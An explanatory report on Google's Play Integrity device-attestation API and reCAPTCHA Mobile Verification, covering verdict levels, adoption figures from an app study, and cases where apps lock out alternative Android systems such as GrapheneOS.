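Suppose the ticket shop from the earlier sections also has an Android app. Google describes the current method in *Make a standard API request*. Under that method, a purchase would go as follows.

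1. When the customer opens the app, it contacts Google Play to prepare for later checks.
2. The customer presses "buy". The app hashes the details of the order and requests a token for that hash, which does the same job as WEI's content binding.
3. Google assesses evidence from the phone and returns a signed, encrypted token containing its verdicts.
4. The app sends the order and the token to the shop's server, which has the token decrypted and verifies it.
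5. The shop decides whether to sell the tickets, ask for more proof or refuse.

Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* says the default verdicts cover whether the customer got the app from Google Play, whether anyone has altered it, and whether the phone is a genuine certified device. Developers can opt in to more signals, including one that shows whether a phone has recently requested an unusual number of tokens. This is much like the rate-limiting indicator that WEI's engineers had left undecided. Another signal, still in beta, lets a developer recognise a phone it has flagged before, even after the owner resets it. WEI's engineers had ruled out giving websites a device ID that would allow this.

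The verdict on the phone has three levels, which Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines as follows:

| Level | What the phone must have | Recent security update? | Open to alternative Android systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Physical Android hardware with an attestation key from Google | Not required | Yes |
| Device | Certified Android from the manufacturer and a locked bootloader | Not required | No |
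| Strong | Everything in the device level | Required within the last year | No |

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and a locked one loads only systems the phone trusts. A phone with GrapheneOS installed and its bootloader locked again still fails the device level, because the system didn't come from the manufacturer. It can reach only the basic level, which a rooted phone can also reach.

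Google used to rely partly on software signals, which a modified system can fake. In December 2024, Google (2024) announced that it would move to hardware-backed attestation for phones with Android 13 or later, and in May 2025 it applied the change to all apps. Google estimated that device verdicts would fall by about 0.4%, but that a new rule on security updates would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. It also expected to collect about 90% fewer signals from each phone for the default verdict.

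### How many apps use it?

MacDonald and Herwig, in *AttestLens* (2026), searched 125,421 Android apps for SafetyNet and Play Integrity. They downloaded the apps in April 2025 from AndroZoo, a research archive, and looked for text that the two services leave in an app's compiled code. Roughly 90% of the apps in each category contained no trace of either service. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

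| Category | Apps | Neither service | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (at least a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The banking figure is surprisingly low, given that GrapheneOS names banks and government services as the main adopters. However, the researchers counted every app with "bank" in its package name, regardless of how many customers it had. About three-quarters of the banking apps that used attestation still referred only to SafetyNet, which had stopped working three months earlier, so many of them were probably neglected. More than half of the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years.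 The figures are therefore weak evidence of what share of bank customers encounter an attestation check.

The researchers then decompiled the apps that contained Play Integrity and found that 6,281 of them called it. In 4,418 of these, both the developer's own code and libraries written by other companies made the calls. In another 1,721, only such libraries did, and in 142, only the developer's own code did. The most common source among the libraries was Firebase Authentication, which is made by Google and handles sign-in. Google's CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, was also common. These libraries often use attestation to protect their own servers, so a developer can add attestation to an app without intending to.

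Code of this kind doesn't show what happens to a phone that fails attestation. The developer might refuse service or only record the verdict. Google stresses that the API itself blocks nobody and that developers decide how to respond.

### Apps that refuse alternative systems

Some developers do refuse to support alternative operating systems. In 2026, GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app didn't support systems such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS because it relied on "certified Android standards".

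The Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet, which holds official documents, also enforces Play Integrity. In February 2025, users asked its developers to remove the requirement. They reported that it blocked GrapheneOS, LineageOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders and some older devices.

GrapheneOS users can't make contactless payments with Google Wallet either. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reported the project's complaint on 30 November. GrapheneOS listed other payment apps that work in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but there are few in North America, where about 35% of its users live. Google's point that developers make the decision is less helpful here, because Google both develops the app and provides the attestation.

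These cases partly support EFF's 2023 prediction about websites. Most apps don't use attestation, but a few of those that do are very hard to replace. A Volkswagen owner can't switch to another carmaker's app, and a citizen can't get official documents from another government.

### Does the API measure security?

GrapheneOS argued in May 2026 that Play Integrity protects Google's business rather than users. In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, the project said that Google accepts phones that have had no security patches for ten years but rejects GrapheneOS, which the project considers far more secure than anything Google allows. It said Google rejects GrapheneOS because the project refuses to license Google Mobile Services and accept the attached conditions.

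Google's current documentation largely supports GrapheneOS's claim about old phones. The device level, which developers receive by default, has no rule about patches. The strong level does, but only on Android 13 or later, and this is the only case where the claim is wrong. An app that requires the strong level could therefore accept an Android 12 phone last patched years ago and reject an Android 13 phone that is 13 months behind. A developer can avoid this by also checking the Android version.

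The claim about GrapheneOS is also right, because no security improvement could get it past the device level. Google requires certification because certified phones run predictable software that has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, which a bank could reasonably value. But GrapheneOS pointed out that services can verify its system through Android's hardware-backed attestation, which lets each service choose the operating systems it accepts. Google confirms that any developer can use this method directly, though it recommends Play Integrity, which handles differences between devices and problems with keys. A bank could accept GrapheneOS with some extra work, and Google could presumably do the same in its verdicts.

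Google's main evidence for the API is that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use, on average, than other apps, a figure from *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*. The figure comes from comparing different groups of apps, not from an experiment. Companies that adopt the API may also take other precautions, and some of the "unauthorised" users may have installed the app from outside Google Play.

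The API probably does stop some abuse, though. Even GrapheneOS said that Google can detect faked device verdicts once people use them on a large scale, and that faking a strong verdict requires keys leaked from protected hardware. The API detects unapproved software well, but it is a much poorer guide to whether a phone is secure, since an approved phone may have years of known flaws.

Google also advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, and to vary their response according to the level of trust. A bank could, for example, ask a customer on GrapheneOS for an extra identity check before a large transfer. The API does not require a complete refusal like Volkswagen's.

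### reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification

In 2026, Google brought a phone check to the web. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced the new service on 22 April. Google was responding to AI agents, which can now browse and buy things by themselves, and the fraud they make possible. Existing reCAPTCHA customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically. Zhen described one new feature, a QR-code challenge, as "AI-resistant" and said Google had designed it to make automated fraud unprofitable.

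Suppose a customer visits the ticket shop on a Linux laptop and Google's software flags the visit as suspicious. Google Cloud describes the challenge roughly as follows.

1. The laptop displays a QR code.
2. The customer scans it with a phone and, on Android, presses a button to confirm.
3. The phone carries out the verification in its trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor.
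4. The customer presses "Done" on the phone and can carry on shopping on the laptop.

An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, the background software that supports Google's apps. An iPhone can use an Apple App Clip, a small temporary app. Someone already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a QR code.

Google Cloud doesn't name Play Integrity in this description or specify what evidence the phone sends. GrapheneOS described the challenge as a way to bring Play Integrity to desktop computers, but said the challenge worked at the time on GrapheneOS with sandboxed Google Play, a version of Google's software that runs without special privileges. A GrapheneOS phone can't obtain a device-level verdict, so the challenge can't have required one at the time.

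| | WEI | reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Device checked | The one the visitor is browsing on | A phone, which may be separate from the browsing device |
| Computers affected | None at first, since it would have started on Android | Any computer on which a site shows the challenge |
| Who can use it | Any website with a secure connection | Websites that use Google's service |
| What the visitor notices | Possibly nothing | A QR code to scan or a button to press |
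| New browser feature | Yes, subject to Chromium's approval process | None |
| Protection for people who can't attest | A holdback, which Google was still considering | A visual or audio puzzle instead |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in November 2023 | In preview since July 2026 |

The challenge should make some attacks more expensive, but Google has published no figures on how well it works. Fraudsters can no longer rely on software that solves picture puzzles and now need access to phones. But click farms already have phones, and their workers can scan codes as easily as solve puzzles. As with WEI, the challenge's effectiveness also depends heavily on whether Google limits how many challenges each phone may complete.

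### What the challenge requires today

In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (9 July 2026), EFF's Cory Doctorow argued that the new challenge was as bad as WEI and would make it much easier for companies to block people using independent versions of Android. He also revived the objection about ad blockers.

The ad-blocking argument is weaker against this challenge than it was against WEI, because a separate phone used to scan the code can't detect extensions in the laptop's browser. The challenge also doesn't threaten rival browsers in the way WEI did, since any of them can display a QR code. But it affects people WEI would not have affected initially. GrapheneOS objected that users of Windows and desktop Linux might need an approved phone to get past reCAPTCHA, even though their computers don't run Android.

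People whose Android system has no Google software fail the phone check, but so far they can solve a puzzle instead. By 28 July, Google had added a notice to its help page calling the phone check experimental and offering visual and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. The notice was absent in March, although the page already listed the Play Services requirement. Google Cloud also says that site owners can't choose which type of challenge their rules trigger, which suggests that a shop can't currently require the phone check.

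The critics were mostly worried about what Google might do next. GrapheneOS expected Google to start requiring hardware-backed attestation, which would exclude GrapheneOS users even if they installed Google's software. Google could also withdraw the puzzles. It has a reason to, because automated systems can sometimes get past them, which is why it introduced the phone check. Neither change would need a new browser feature, so Chromium's API owners would have no say. But Google hasn't announced either change, and its customers would lose sales if honest visitors couldn't get through.

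The 24 July 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* lists the QR challenge as part of a preview, a stage before general release. Later entries, up to 25 August, don't change that status, and Google does not appear to have announced a general release by early December.

### The EU's age-verification app

A website that must check its visitors' ages may not be able to offer a puzzle instead of attestation. In July 2025, critics of the European Union's age-verification app objected that it required an iPhone or a Google-approved Android device. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, the app's developer, Scytales, replied that it was a white-label product, which others can adapt and release under their own names. National governments could presumably drop the requirement from their own versions, but any that kept it would make proof of age depend on whether Apple or Google, both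 American companies, approved a person's phone.

Several European companies are promoting their own system, Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS opposes it too, arguing that it would still lock out people whose hardware or software lacked approval. GrapheneOS considers it far worse than Android's built-in attestation, which at least lets each service decide which systems to accept. It would prefer that services did not exclude people by operating system at all.
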